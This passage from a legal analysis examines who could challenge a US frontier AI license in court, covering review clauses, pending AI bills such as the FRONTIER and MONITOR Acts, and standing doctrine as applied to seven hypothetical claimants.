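The Department of Commerce, where most of the current AI bills would put the regulator, is not on the list. Nor are the Departments of Energy and Homeland Security, which would have the main role under two other bills. Even for a listed agency, the Hobbs Act covers only the decisions that the list describes, so giving the job to the FCC, for example, would not settle whether the Act covers AI licenses.

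Congress can change the list and often has. It added the housing orders in 1988 and the railroad safety decisions in 1992. It added the Merit Systems Protection Board, which hears appeals by federal employees, in 1978 and removed it in 1982.

Congress can also leave the list alone and provide in a licensing law that courts shall review the license as the Hobbs Act prescribes. Section 2239 has such a provision. Someone drafting an AI bill might well borrow it, because it sends challenges straight to a court of appeals and requires them to be filed within 60 days, which would appeal to developers who want certainty. The bill would then also adopt the Hobbs Act's words "party aggrieved." If it had an intervention procedure as well, Congress would have adopted the rule in *NRC v. Texas*, possibly without debating whether outsiders should be able to sue.

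### What happens without a review clause

If an AI licensing law had no review clause, the APA would apply. Anyone harmed by a final agency action could sue, normally in a federal district court, because the courts of appeals hear challenges to agencies directly only when a statute provides for it. Plaintiffs can usually choose between the district where they live and the one where the agency has its headquarters. As in *Corner Post*, they would have six years from their injury to sue.

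Congress could not avoid this by calling the license something else, because the APA's definition of a license includes an approval, a registration and any other form of permission. But the agency's action must be final. In *Bennett v. Spear* (1997), the Supreme Court said that a final action completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. An approval that a company needs before it can release a model would easily qualify, but an evaluator's report that the company could lawfully ignore probably would not.

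A plaintiff can sue under the APA without having taken part in the agency's process. The Supreme Court held in *Darby v. Cisneros* (1993) that plaintiffs may also skip an appeal within the agency unless a statute or rule requires one. Staying silent is still risky, because courts often refuse to consider an argument that nobody raised with the agency. In *Department of Transportation v. Public Citizen* (2004), opponents of a rule on Mexican trucks argued that the government had not studied alternatives to it. The justices rejected the argument because the opponents had not suggested any alternatives when they had the chance.

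The APA gives outsiders much weaker rights in the agency's own proceedings. It requires a trial-like hearing only where another statute calls for a decision on the record after a hearing. If an AI law had no hearing provision, a critic of a model could write to the regulator but could not insist on presenting witnesses or questioning the developer's witnesses. That critic would have less say in the licensing decision than an NRC intervenor has, but a clearer path to court than Fasken had.

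The six-year limit also helps challengers less than its length suggests, because developers replace their models quickly and a judge may dismiss a case about a model that nobody uses any longer. If the company has published the model's weights, the numerical parameters that let others run it, canceling the approval will not retrieve the copies. To prevent that, a challenger would need to persuade the court to suspend the approval before release. The APA allows this, but judges generally require a strong case and evidence that waiting for a ruling would cause serious harm.

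### Review clauses in other licensing laws

Congress has worded its review clauses in many ways, and an AI bill could copy any of them. The table gives the main types.

| Law | Decision | Who may seek review | Court and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Atomic Energy Act and Hobbs Act | NRC licenses | A party harmed by the license | Court of appeals, 60 days |
| Federal Power Act | Licenses for hydroelectric dams | A party that first asked the agency for a rehearing | Court of appeals, 60 days after the rehearing order |
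| Communications Act, section 402(b) | Broadcast licenses | Any person whose interests the decision adversely affects | D.C. Circuit, 30 days |
| APA, where no other clause applies | Any final agency action | Any person aggrieved | Usually a district court, six years |
| Export Control Reform Act | Export licenses | Nobody, under the APA | None |

Two laws can both limit court review to parties and still exclude very different numbers of people, depending on what the agency requires for admission. The Federal Power Act looks stricter than the Hobbs Act because a challenger must have been a party before the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC) and must also ask it for a rehearing within 30 days of the order. In court, the challenger can generally raise only the objections in that request. But it is much easier to become a party at FERC than at the NRC. FERC's rules require an intervenor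 to explain its interest and position, but not to submit anything like a contention. Anyone who files a timely motion to intervene becomes a party automatically if nobody opposes it within 15 days. Fasken could probably have met that standard with a few pages about its land.

Under section 402(b) of the Communications Act, someone can appeal the grant of a broadcast license without having been a party. But a person who stayed out of the proceeding must first petition the FCC to reconsider, so the agency can correct any mistake itself. Congress can deliberately choose different wording for different orders from the same agency. Most other FCC orders come under the Hobbs Act, while broadcast licenses come under the more open wording of section 402(b).

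Congress can also bar almost all court challenges. In the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, it exempted the Department of Commerce's export control decisions from the APA's provisions on judicial review. That leaves mainly constitutional and ultra vires claims, which rarely succeed. Changji Esquel, a Chinese textile company, brought an ultra vires claim after the department put it on a trade blacklist over alleged forced labor, but in 2022 the D.C. Circuit held that the claim was unlikely to succeed. This matters for AI because the same department would house the new regulator, and because Congress may regard testing of dangerous capabilities as a matter of national security. If Congress added a frontier AI license to the export control statute instead of writing a separate statute, both outsiders and developers would have almost no way to challenge licensing decisions in court.

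A law could also keep the word "party" and define it more broadly. The APA's definition for agency proceedings includes a person who properly seeks to be admitted as a party and is entitled to it as of right. If an AI law adopted that definition in its review clause, someone the regulator wrongly turned away could challenge the license itself. Under *NRC v. Texas*, that person must first get a court to overturn the refusal.

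### The bills in Congress

None of the frontier AI bills in Congress has become law. Any that have not passed when the current Congress ends on January 3, 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compared the three main proposals on December 4. Each would create a new regulator in the Department of Commerce to arrange evaluations of advanced models, and would let the government block dangerous ones. None would override stronger state laws. The comparison covers safety requirements but not hearings or judicial review.

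The MONITOR Act comes closest to nuclear licensing, because a developer would need the government's approval before releasing an advanced model. Senator Adam Schiff, a California Democrat, introduced it on December 3, according to a press release carried by Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that would in effect formalize the Trump administration's current approach. Making approval a legal requirement would also make it easier to challenge in court. An informal clearance that a company does not legally need is hard to challenge, because canceling it would not make the release unlawful. A required approval is a license in the APA's sense, and an outsider could ask a court to cancel it.

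Under the MONITOR Act, independent organizations would test AI models. The APA covers only federal agencies, so an outsider probably could not sue over a private tester's favorable report. But the outsider could argue that the government should not have relied on the report when it approved the model.

The SAFE AI Act is a discussion draft by two Democrats, Don Beyer and Sara Jacobs, and a Republican, Celeste Maloy. Government evaluators would work inside AI companies and test models before the companies deployed them, even for internal use. Models would have to meet federal safety standards, and the Secretary of Commerce could block a release that seemed unacceptably dangerous. Most of the draft would not take effect for 18 months.

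*Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, 2026), which announced the three sponsors' outline in November, promised "strong government oversight and due process". The promise of due process offers outsiders little hope, because due process mainly protects people whose own liberty or property the government takes away. Here that would usually mean a developer facing a penalty or an order to stop. A neighbor or competitor who objects that the government was too lenient seldom has a due process claim.

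The third proposal, the FRONTIER Act, exists in two versions. LegiScan's *US HB9925* (2026) lists the original, H.R. 9925, as introduced on July 23, 2026, with three sponsors from each party. Representatives Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, and Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, led that version. Trahan has since revised it, and Obernolte has not formally joined the new version. According to Hashim and colleagues, the act is the least prescriptive of the three proposals and sets no binding federal safety standards.

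The July version would cover models trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. It used the word "license" for the organizations that would check developers' work. Under the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security would license independent verification organizations after finding, among other things, that they were independent of the AI industry. The largest developers would have to hire one of these organizations, but nobody would need the government's permission to release a model.

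The bill would let the Secretary of Commerce suspend or restrict a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk", according to the *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) from Rep. Lori Trahan's office. It defined catastrophic risk by outcomes such as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, from a single incident. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, and the Secretary would have to make a new finding to renew it. The developer could ask for an expedited hearing, where the Secretary would have to justify the order. Only the federal district court in Washington, D.C., could review the order, with an appeal to the D.C. Circuit.

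The summary describes no hearing for outsiders and no deadline for going to court. The review provision it describes covers disputes over emergency orders, which restrict developers, so people who think the government has done too little would need a different kind of case. If the bill had no other review clause for the verification licenses, an outsider could challenge a license under the APA. The challenger might be a rival verification company or a safety group that believed the licensed organization was too close to the developers it was supposed to check.

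The FRONTIER Act grew out of a longer draft bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, which Obernolte and Trahan released in June 2026. The draft runs to over 250 pages, according to the Cato Institute. The part on frontier models in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026* (2026) covers transparency, independent verification and whistleblower protection. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft would also write into law the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which tests AI models for the Department of Commerce, and have the Secretary of Commerce appoint its director. In a release from the Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, Scott Peters, a Democratic sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, called the draft a starting point for a better and more targeted bill.

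Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, introduced the oldest of the proposals, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, in September 2025. The bill would have the Department of Energy run a testing program for models above the same computing threshold. Developers would have to take part and hand over code, training data and model weights on request. Anyone who deployed a model without complying would face a fine of at least $1 million a day.

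Unlike a licensing scheme, the bill has no step at which the Secretary of Energy approves or rejects a model. The department would test the model and give the developer a formal report on the risks. A developer that had cooperated fully could release the model even if the report was alarming. The bill provides no hearing for outsiders and has no judicial review clause, so the APA would govern a challenge. But the report would have no direct legal consequences, so a court would probably not treat it as a final action.

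A license might come later, because the Secretary would have to recommend to Congress, within 360 days, a permanent system of federal oversight that includes licensing requirements. A broader Senate draft from Sen. Blackburn's office includes a title with the same section headings as the Hawley-Blumenthal bill. *AI panic sparks rare bipartisan moment on Capitol Hill* (Solender, 2026) reported in September that Hawley and Blumenthal were pressing congressional leaders for a vote on an AI bill of theirs.

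In the table below, "APA default" means that any person aggrieved by a final action could sue, usually in a district court and within six years.

| Proposal | Approval before release | Hearing or intervention for outsiders | Who may seek review | Court and time limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hawley-Blumenthal bill (September 2025) | No, but developers must take part in testing | None | No clause, so APA default | APA default |
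| Great American AI Act draft (June 2026) | Transparency duties and independent verification | No right to a hearing unless the text grants one | APA default unless the text provides otherwise | APA default unless the text provides otherwise |
| FRONTIER Act, original (July 2026) | No, but Commerce may suspend or restrict a model | None in the sponsors' summary | For emergency orders, the developer; the summary names nobody else | District court in Washington, D.C., then the D.C. Circuit; no time limit in the summary |
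| FRONTIER Act, revised | No, but the government may block a model | No right to a hearing unless the text grants one | APA default unless the text provides otherwise | APA default unless the text provides otherwise |
| SAFE AI Act draft (December 2026) | Federal testing and standards, with power to block | No right to a hearing unless the text grants one | APA default unless the text provides otherwise | APA default unless the text provides otherwise |
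| MONITOR Act (December 2026) | Yes | No right to a hearing unless the text grants one | APA default unless the text provides otherwise | APA default unless the text provides otherwise |

### When the regulator can only block a model

Under most of these proposals, a company may release a model unless the government stops it. Two other proposals from 2026 work similarly. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a House bill, sponsored by Ted Lieu of California, that would let the Department of Homeland Security order a company to shut down a model in certain emergencies. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026) reports that Senate negotiators wanted the federal government to be able to block unsafe models and AI companies to have a duty of care.

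This structure matters more to outsiders than the choice between "party" and "person". ISP could not lawfully store spent fuel without its license, so its opponents had a government decision to challenge, and canceling the license would have stopped the project. If the law already allows a company to release its model, there may be no such decision for an opponent to challenge. The developer would be better placed to sue, because an order to stop is plainly a final action and it restrains the developer.

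Electricity regulation has a close parallel. Under the Federal Power Act, a new rate can take effect automatically if FERC does not act on it in time. In 2014 FERC's four commissioners split evenly over the results of an auction that had sharply raised the price of generating capacity in New England, so the new rates took effect without a decision. The consumer group Public Citizen sued, but the D.C. Circuit ruled in 2016 that it could not review the rates because FERC had issued no order. In 2018 Congress changed the law so that such a deadlock counts as an order accepting the rates, and opponents can challenge that order in court. Congress could write a similar provision for AI that counts a model's release at the end of a waiting period as an approval.

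Some bills might produce a reviewable decision without requiring approval. If evaluators under the SAFE AI Act had to certify that a model met federal standards before the company could deploy it, the certificate would have the same effect as a license, and a court would probably treat it as one. If the company could deploy the model once the tests were over and the Secretary had not objected, an outsider could challenge only the Secretary's failure to object. In the original FRONTIER Act, the decision closest to granting a license was lifting an emergency order, which the Secretary had to do once the risk had passed. An opponent could argue that the Secretary had lifted the order without good reason. But if the order expired after 90 days because the Secretary had not renewed it, there would be no decision to review.

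### Challenging a failure to act

The APA lets people sue over inaction. It defines agency action to include a failure to act, and it allows courts to compel action that an agency has "unlawfully withheld or unreasonably delayed". The Supreme Court has interpreted this narrowly. In *Norton v. Southern Utah Wilderness Alliance* (2004), an environmental group complained that the Bureau of Land Management was letting off-road vehicles damage land that the law required it to keep suitable for wilderness protection. The justices unanimously rejected the claim, holding that a court can compel only a discrete action that the law requires the agency to take, and that the bureau had discretion over how to protect the land.

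Decisions not to enforce the law are even harder to challenge. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), prisoners facing execution by lethal injection asked the Food and Drug Administration to stop states from using drugs it had not approved for that purpose. The agency refused, and the Supreme Court held that courts should presume they cannot review such a refusal. The Court reasoned that an agency has to decide how to spend limited resources, and that when it declines to act, it generally does not use its coercive power over anyone. Congress can overcome the presumption by giving the agency standards to follow. The Court contrasted a labor law under which the Secretary of Labor "shall" sue over a union election after finding probable cause of a violation. In *Dunlop v. Bachowski* (1975), it had allowed limited review of the Secretary's refusal to sue under that law.

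On these precedents, an outsider would probably fail to force the government to block a model under the original FRONTIER Act. The bill allowed the Secretary of Commerce to issue an emergency order but did not require one. A verification organization that found an imminent catastrophic risk had to refer the model to the Secretary within 72 hours, but the Secretary only had to consider the referral. The federal government could restrict a model on that ground only through the same section, so an outsider could not turn to another agency either. If Congress wanted courts to be able to review a refusal to issue an order, it could provide that the Secretary "shall" issue one on finding a specified level of risk. Even then, the Secretary might avoid the duty by not making the finding.

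Deadlines for writing rules are easier to enforce. The original FRONTIER Act gave the Under Secretary 180 days to issue three sets of rules, covering developers' safety frameworks, licenses for verification organizations, and which changes to models and frameworks count as significant. Issuing each set would be a discrete action required by law, so if the Under Secretary missed a deadline, someone harmed by the delay could ask a court to order the rules, though not to dictate their contents. Judges do not always act as soon as a deadline passes. Under a 1984 D.C. Circuit decision, *Telecommunications Research and Action Center v. FCC*, they weigh factors such as any timetable set by Congress, the agency's competing priorities, and whether the delay threatens human health.

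The Hawley-Blumenthal bill would similarly require the Secretary of Energy to set up the testing program within 90 days. The duty to send Congress a plan for permanent oversight would be harder to enforce, because courts have generally left it to Congress to deal with late or inadequate reports.

An outsider could also ask the regulator to make a rule or tighten an existing one. In *Massachusetts v. EPA* (2007), the Supreme Court reviewed the Environmental Protection Agency's refusal to regulate greenhouse gases from new cars and found its reasons inadequate. The justices described this kind of review as extremely limited, but someone who asks for enforcement can normally expect even less. Under the original FRONTIER Act, a safety group could have petitioned for stricter minimum requirements for developers' frameworks and challenged an unreasonable refusal in court. A successful challenge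 could affect every covered developer, but it would take too long to stop the release of a particular model.

Some of the bills would instead let people sue the companies. Under the original FRONTIER Act, state attorneys general who opted in could seek penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day from developers that broke the transparency or verification requirements. The SAFE AI draft would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models took against third parties. In neither kind of lawsuit would the plaintiff need to have been a party before the regulator, because the defendant would be the company and the court would not need to cancel a license.

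## Who could contest a frontier AI license

The following example is hypothetical. Suppose Congress has created a regulator that must approve every frontier model before its release. The regulator has just licensed a new model from a large developer, on condition that the developer blocks most questions about viruses. Seven claimants want a court to cancel or change the license:

- A rival developer complains that the regulator excused the new model from a costly test that the rival's own model had to pass.
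- A state expects to spend more on dealing with fraud and cyberattacks, and has its own law restricting such models.
- A safety organization thinks the testing was inadequate.
- An employee of the developer helped run the tests and thinks the results were too poor for a release.
- A drug research company, whose software runs on the developer's models, objects to the condition about viruses because it would cripple the software.
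- A member of the public fears a catastrophe that would harm everyone.
- A resident near the data center that runs the model complains of noise and pressure on the local water supply.

A challenger's chances depend partly on how the licensing law is worded, as three hypothetical laws show. Law A copies the nuclear system, so only parties to the licensing proceeding may seek judicial review, and an outsider becomes a party by offering an acceptable contention. Law B lets "any person adversely affected" by a license seek review. Law C has no review clause, so the Administrative Procedure Act governs.

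### Party status and constitutional standing

Congress can drop the requirement of party status, as it does in laws B and C, because that requirement comes from a statute, but it cannot waive the requirement of standing in federal court, which comes from Article III of the Constitution. Article III limits the courts to "Cases" and "Controversies". The Endangered Species Act, for example, lets "any person" sue over violations, but in *Lujan v. Defenders of Wildlife* (1992), the Supreme Court held that conservationists with only indefinite plans to revisit the places where the threatened animals lived lacked standing.

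The current test for standing is in the Supreme Court's *Food and Drug Administration v. Alliance for Hippocratic Medicine* (2024). The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had relaxed its restrictions on mifepristone, an abortion drug, and doctors and medical associations opposed to abortion sued. They neither prescribed nor used the drug, and the FDA required nothing of them. Justice Kavanaugh, writing for a unanimous Court, held that they lacked standing.

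Under *Alliance*, a challenger needs an injury that is real, personal, and either present or likely to happen soon. The government's action must be a likely cause of the injury, and a court order must be likely to relieve it. A company can usually meet this test when it challenges a rule that binds it. People who object to how the government regulates someone else have more difficulty, because their injury depends on how others respond. They must show a predictable chain of events from the government's decision to their harm. All seven claimants are in this position, since the license binds only the developer.

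Laws B and C set nearly the same statutory test. In *Food and Drug Administration v. R. J. Reynolds Vapor Co.* (2025), retailers challenged the FDA's refusal to let a manufacturer sell flavored e-cigarettes. The tobacco law let "any person adversely affected" by such a refusal seek review, and the FDA argued that this meant only the manufacturer. Justice Barrett, writing for seven justices of the Supreme Court, presumed that the phrase means the same in other statutes as in the APA, and let the retailers sue. Under this "zone of interests" test, the challenger's interest must arguably be one that the licensing law protects or regulates. Most challengers pass easily. Laws B and C could still differ in the deadline for suing and in which court hears the case.

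The table shows who could probably challenge the license itself. Anyone the regulator refused to admit under law A could appeal the refusal, but would need constitutional standing for that appeal too.

| Claimant | Constitutional standing | Law A: admitted parties | Law B: any person adversely affected | Law C: APA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rival developer | Probably | Probably not | Uncertain | Uncertain |
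| State | Uncertain | Uncertain, and only if admitted | Uncertain | Uncertain |
| Safety organization | No, unless a named member has it | Only through such a member, and if admitted | Only through such a member | Only through such a member |
| Employee | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |
| Drug research company | Probably | Uncertain, and only if admitted | Probably | Probably |
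| Person who fears a catastrophe | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not | Almost certainly not |
| Resident near the data center | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not | Probably not |

The safety organization, the employee, the resident and the person who fears a catastrophe would probably fail under all three laws. Replacing "party" with "person" would not help them, so the intervention rule is not the reason they are excluded. That rule matters most to the drug research company, which could probably sue under laws B and C but might never be admitted under law A. It could also decide the outcome for the rival and the state.

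Congress could tell the regulator to admit people to its proceedings who have no standing in court, because Article III's standing requirement does not bind agencies. The safety organization could then present evidence and question the developer's witnesses. But taking part would not entitle it to sue afterward, because the D.C. Circuit held in *Fund Democracy v. SEC* (2002) that participation in an agency's proceeding does not by itself give anyone standing.

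### The rival and the drug research company

Financial harm is the easiest injury to prove. In *Alliance*, Kavanaugh wrote that regulating a business often harms others, including its competitors, suppliers and customers. A year later, in the Supreme Court's *Diamond Alternative Energy, LLC v. Environmental Protection Agency* (2025), he applied this to companies that sell gasoline and other liquid fuels. The Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) had approved California rules that made carmakers build more electric cars. The fuel companies did not have to obey the rules, but fewer gasoline cars meant lower fuel sales.

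California replied that canceling the rules would change nothing, since buyers wanted electric cars anyway. Kavanaugh, writing for a 7-2 majority, asked why the state was then still defending them. He relied on common sense about markets and on California's own forecasts, and did not require the fuel companies to provide statements from an economist or a carmaker. Even a small amount of extra revenue would have been enough for standing.

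The drug research company is in much the same position as the fuel companies, because the condition on viruses restricts a product it depends on. Its claim is weakest on whether a court order would help, since the developer might keep blocking questions about viruses voluntarily, for fear of helping someone make a weapon. The company would need evidence that the developer would stop blocking them, such as the developer's own objections to the condition. A laboratory that buys the company's software would be a step further from the license. Skadden's *Supreme Court Rules That Commonsense Economic Principles Can Establish Standing* (2025) points out that *Diamond* leaves open how far such claims extend, and that evidence of the regulation's effect would strengthen them.

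Under law A, the drug research company would have to contest the application before it knew what the license would say. If the condition appeared only in the final license, the company would have to ask for late admission, arguing that the condition was new information, and the proceeding might already have closed.

The rival can probably show that a competing model will take customers from it. It might have trouble meeting the zone-of-interests test, because a law meant to prevent dangerous releases does not obviously protect developers' profits. In 1989 the D.C. Circuit turned away hazardous waste treatment companies that wanted stricter rules on other people's waste, which would have brought them business. But in 1998 the Supreme Court let banks challenge a decision that allowed credit unions to take on more customers, because the statute limited the credit unions' market. The rival's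 best argument is that the AI law regulates it too, and that the regulator applied a test to one developer but not the other.

In *Bost v. Illinois State Board of Elections*, the Supreme Court (2026) held that candidates can challenge the rules for counting votes whether or not those rules hurt their chances. The rival could also argue that an applicant has a similar interest in fair licensing. But the Court tied its reasoning to the democratic process, so a judge might well refuse to extend it to a commercial license.

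Law A would probably keep the rival out. In *Envirocare of Utah v. NRC* (1999), a company with a license to dispose of radioactive waste tried to intervene when the NRC considered licenses for its competitors. The NRC refused because the company complained only about competition. The D.C. Circuit upheld the refusal, even though the same interest might have been enough for standing in court. Because the D.C. Circuit relied on *Chevron*, another court could now interpret similar wording more generously.

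### The state

Louisiana is testing how far a state can go in challenging a federal approval of someone else's product. The state, which bans most abortions, sued over a 2023 FDA decision that let patients receive mifepristone by mail without seeing a doctor in person. It says the mailed pills defeat its ban and increase its Medicaid spending on emergency care, according to the Washington Examiner's *Supreme Court lifts block on mail-order abortion pills*.

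A trial judge and the Fifth Circuit both found that Louisiana had standing, according to *Louisiana v. FDA* by the health policy organization KFF. On May 1, 2026, the Fifth Circuit suspended the FDA's decision during the appeal (Religion Clause, *5th Circuit Stays FDA Ruling That Allows Mail Order Delivery of Mifepristone*, 2026). The Supreme Court then lifted the suspension. KFF's *Supreme Court Leaves Mifepristone Access Unchanged* says it is unclear whether the justices think Louisiana has standing. In September a Fifth Circuit panel questioned the state closely about standing, according to Law360's *5th Circ. Appears Skeptical Of La. Abortion Pill Suit*.

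The state in the AI example faces the same uncertainty. Its spending on fraud resembles an example the Supreme Court gave in *Alliance* of harm that does not give standing. If an agency raises a speed limit from 65 to 80 miles per hour, an emergency room doctor cannot sue on the ground that more crash victims may arrive. In *United States v. Texas* (2023), the Court also warned that a state's case for standing weakens when a federal policy affects its budget only indirectly. A state generally cannot sue the federal government simply to protect its residents.

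A state would have a much stronger case for standing if it could show a direct injury to itself. Massachusetts had standing in *Massachusetts v. EPA* because rising seas threatened coastal land it owned, even though climate change affects the whole world. A state contesting an AI license could show that criminals had used the model to attack the state's own computers, or that the federal license overrode state law. The override argument would be weak under the three main bills now in Congress, which would leave stronger state laws in place.

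### The safety organization

The medical associations in *Alliance* said that the FDA had forced them to spend money on studies, petitions and public education. Kavanaugh answered that an organization "cannot spend its way into standing". A safety organization that paid for its own evaluation of the new model would not gain standing that way either. The full Fifth Circuit relied heavily on *Alliance* in April 2026 in holding that two legal aid groups and a county could not challenge a Texas immigration law. 600 Camp's *Organizational Injury Standing* (2026) explains that the law applied only to people in the state illegally, not to the plaintiffs.

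As in an NRC proceeding, an organization can also rely on a named member who has standing. In *Summers v. Earth Island Institute* (2009), the Supreme Court held that a likelihood that someone in a large membership will be harmed is not enough. The member's injury must also be more than distress, as the Court emphasized in *National Park Service v. National Trust for Historic Preservation* (2026), when five justices suspended the injunction against the White House ballroom on August 31. The D.C. Circuit had upheld the injunction earlier that month.

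The Trust had relied on a single member, Alison Hoagland, an architectural historian who expected to visit the area around the White House about once a month. She said the ballroom's size would injure her aesthetic and historical interests. The majority called this distaste and held that her expertise made no difference. Chief Justice Roberts, writing for four dissenters, objected that under the ruling a desire to look at the White House cannot give someone standing, even though a desire to look at a crocodile can.

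Dorf on Law's *Standing Doctrine in Environmental Cases Was Always Too Strict* (2026) sides with the dissent and argues that the majority misapplied *Lujan*. In *The Supreme Court's Ballroom Non-Decision* (2026), Molly Roberts writes that the ruling left the law murkier. The Court decided only that the government would probably win on standing, so it could still change course. For now, a safety organization cannot expect to get into court just because one of its members is an expert on AI risk and deeply alarmed.

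An organization does have standing when the government acts against it directly. Faegre Drinker's *Supreme Court Decides First Choice Women's Resource Centers, Inc. v. Davenport* (2026) describes a religious nonprofit that could contest New Jersey's subpoena for donor information. If the AI regulator demanded the safety organization's donor list, the organization could challenge that demand, but it still could not challenge the license.

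The organization might do better by asking for information. In *Federal Election Commission v. Akins* (1998), the Supreme Court let voters sue over records that the voters said a lobbying group had to disclose. An AI law could similarly entitle the public to see a model's test results. Someone who needed the results and did not get them could then have standing to sue. A court would normally order the regulator to release the results rather than cancel the license.

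### The employee and the resident

The employee knows more about the model than any other claimant but would probably lack standing. The government conceded in *Alliance* that a doctor it forced to act against their conscience would have a real injury, but the AI license does not force the employee to do anything. The developer assigns the work, and the employee can object or resign. If the developer fired them for objecting, they might have a claim against it under employment law, but canceling the license would not restore their job. They could still serve as a witness for another claimant if the law protected them for disclosing confidential results.

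The resident has an injury that courts readily accept. In *Duke Power v. Carolina Environmental Study Group* (1978), people who lived near planned nuclear plants had standing partly because the plants would heat the lakes they used. But those plants would probably not have been built without the federal law that the neighbors were challenging. The data center in the example already exists, and the developer could still run an older model there if a court canceled the license. The resident's chances would improve with evidence that the developer was expanding the site specifically for the new model. The resident would have a better chance challenging a permit for the building itself.

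### A danger to everyone

The Court said in *Akins* that a concrete harm can support standing even if a great many people suffer it, and gave mass injuries as an example. But a person who challenges a license because they fear a catastrophe must also show that the harm is likely and that this license makes it likely. A general fear of what AI may do falls well short of that.

Courts have occasionally accepted a small increase in risk as grounds for standing. In *Natural Resources Defense Council v. EPA* (2006), an environmental group challenged exemptions for a pesticide that damages the ozone layer. Based on an expert's figures, the added lifetime risk of skin cancer was about 1 in 200,000, and the D.C. Circuit reasoned that two to four of the group's nearly half a million members would develop the disease. A year later, the same court required both a substantial increase in risk and a substantial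 probability of harm after the increase. *Summers* rejected reliance on statistics about an organization's members, which makes the 2006 reasoning harder to repeat.

The claimant would have to estimate how much releasing the licensed model adds to the danger from models people can already use. A forecast about AI as a whole does not provide that estimate. Insurers and engineers can estimate many industrial risks from past accidents, but a catastrophe of this kind has no such record. The claimant also could not succeed by arguing that nobody else could sue. The Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Alliance* and wrote that people who object to what the law allows others to do can take their concerns to Congress and the executive branch.

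### Writing a contention about a model

Even a claimant with a clear financial injury would have to offer a contention under law A. Suppose the rival claims that the regulator wrongly waived a test. Under the NRC's standard, the rival would have to support that claim with specifics from the application and with facts or expert opinion. A challenger can do this for a spent fuel store, because the applicant's environmental report is largely public and an outside hydrologist can study the same aquifer.

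An AI developer would probably want to keep much of its application secret. Detailed test results could show a competitor how it trained the model, or show a criminal which safeguards fail. Outsiders cannot repeat the tests without access to the model. They could only criticize the published summary, and the developer could answer that the confidential part addresses their objection. They could not easily allege that something was missing, since they would not know what the application contained.

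The NRC has partly solved this problem. Many of its hearing notices have allowed a potential party to ask, usually within 10 days, for sensitive documents it needs to write a contention. Recipients must keep the documents confidential. An AI regulator could do the same with test reports and perhaps allow supervised access to the model. Giving the rival such access would be harder to justify than giving it to an independent expert, and the regulator might reasonably refuse to let anyone copy the weights.

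Vague licensing criteria would also make a license harder to contest. Petitioners can see from the NRC's detailed regulations which findings a contention can address. If the AI law only required the regulator to refuse models that posed an unacceptable risk, opponents would struggle to show that any one test result mattered. More detailed rules would make this easier but could also limit what opponents could argue. If the regulator had approved a particular test by rule, a provision like the NRC's ban on challenging its regulations in a hearing would stop opponents from arguing that the test was poor.

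The NRC also relies on distance to decide who has an interest in a reactor. A model has no comparable location, because someone on one continent can use it to attack a computer on another. The regulator therefore could not presume that everyone within a certain distance had standing. It would have to ask how the model might harm each petitioner, and a customer or a known target of attacks could answer that more easily than someone with diffuse fears.

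### Timing

Outsiders often discover what a model can do by using it after its release. If the regulator held its proceeding beforehand, the deadline for contentions could pass before anyone outside the developer and the government had tried the model. New test results might count as good cause for a late contention, but only if the proceeding was still open.

A hearing on the NRC's new Standard track should end 262 days after the notice. Anthropic announced the release of Claude Fable 5.2 on November 9, 2026. For a Standard hearing to end by then, the notice would have had to appear around February 20. If the notice had appeared on the day of the release, the hearing would end around July 29, 2027. Even the shortest track, at 147 days, would have required a notice in mid-June.

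Developers replace their own models, and overtake one another's, much faster than that. Claude Fable 5.2 was released on November 9. Eight days later, the research group Epoch AI reported that OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied with it on an index of many benchmarks. Reuters reported in September that OpenAI had planned to release an earlier version, GPT-6.1 Astra, in October but shelved it after safety tests. A regulator that ran a full hearing on each version would often still be examining one model when its successor was ready.

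Court review adds time. The D.C. Circuit ruled in the case of the excluded opponents of the New Mexico waste site 15 months after Holtec received its license. But an appeal does not necessarily delay the license, because a licensing board's decision takes effect by default even while an appeal is pending, as the NRC explained in its March 2026 proposal. If the AI regulator followed that practice, the developer could release the model as soon as the board ruled in its favor.

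### What a court could do after the release

A challenger who cannot wait may ask a court for an emergency order. In the ballroom case, the trial judge granted one 26 days after the Trust requested it. The D.C. Circuit suspended most of the order 17 days later, and construction continued. When the Supreme Court intervened, the majority gave great weight to statements by intelligence and security officials that stopping the work would cause harm. The government could file similar statements about a frontier model, especially if the military used it. A judge would weigh the claimed harm against the challenger's injury, and lost sales would look small by comparison.

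Courts can also suspend an approval that has been in force for years, as the Fifth Circuit did with mifepristone. The trial judge had preferred to wait because the FDA was reviewing its own decision. According to the Fifth Circuit's opinion, in an appendix filed by the drug's distributor, Danco (2026), the FDA had begun its review in September 2025 and was still collecting data in April 2026. A frontier model could easily become outdated during a pause that long.

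If the challenger won while the model was still on sale, the court could cancel the license, and the developer would have to withdraw the model. The court could also leave the license in force while the regulator corrected its mistake. Under the D.C. Circuit's test in *Allied-Signal v. NRC* (1993), the choice depends on how serious the error is and how much disruption cancellation would cause. The case for leaving the license in force would therefore grow stronger as businesses came to rely on the model during the lawsuit.

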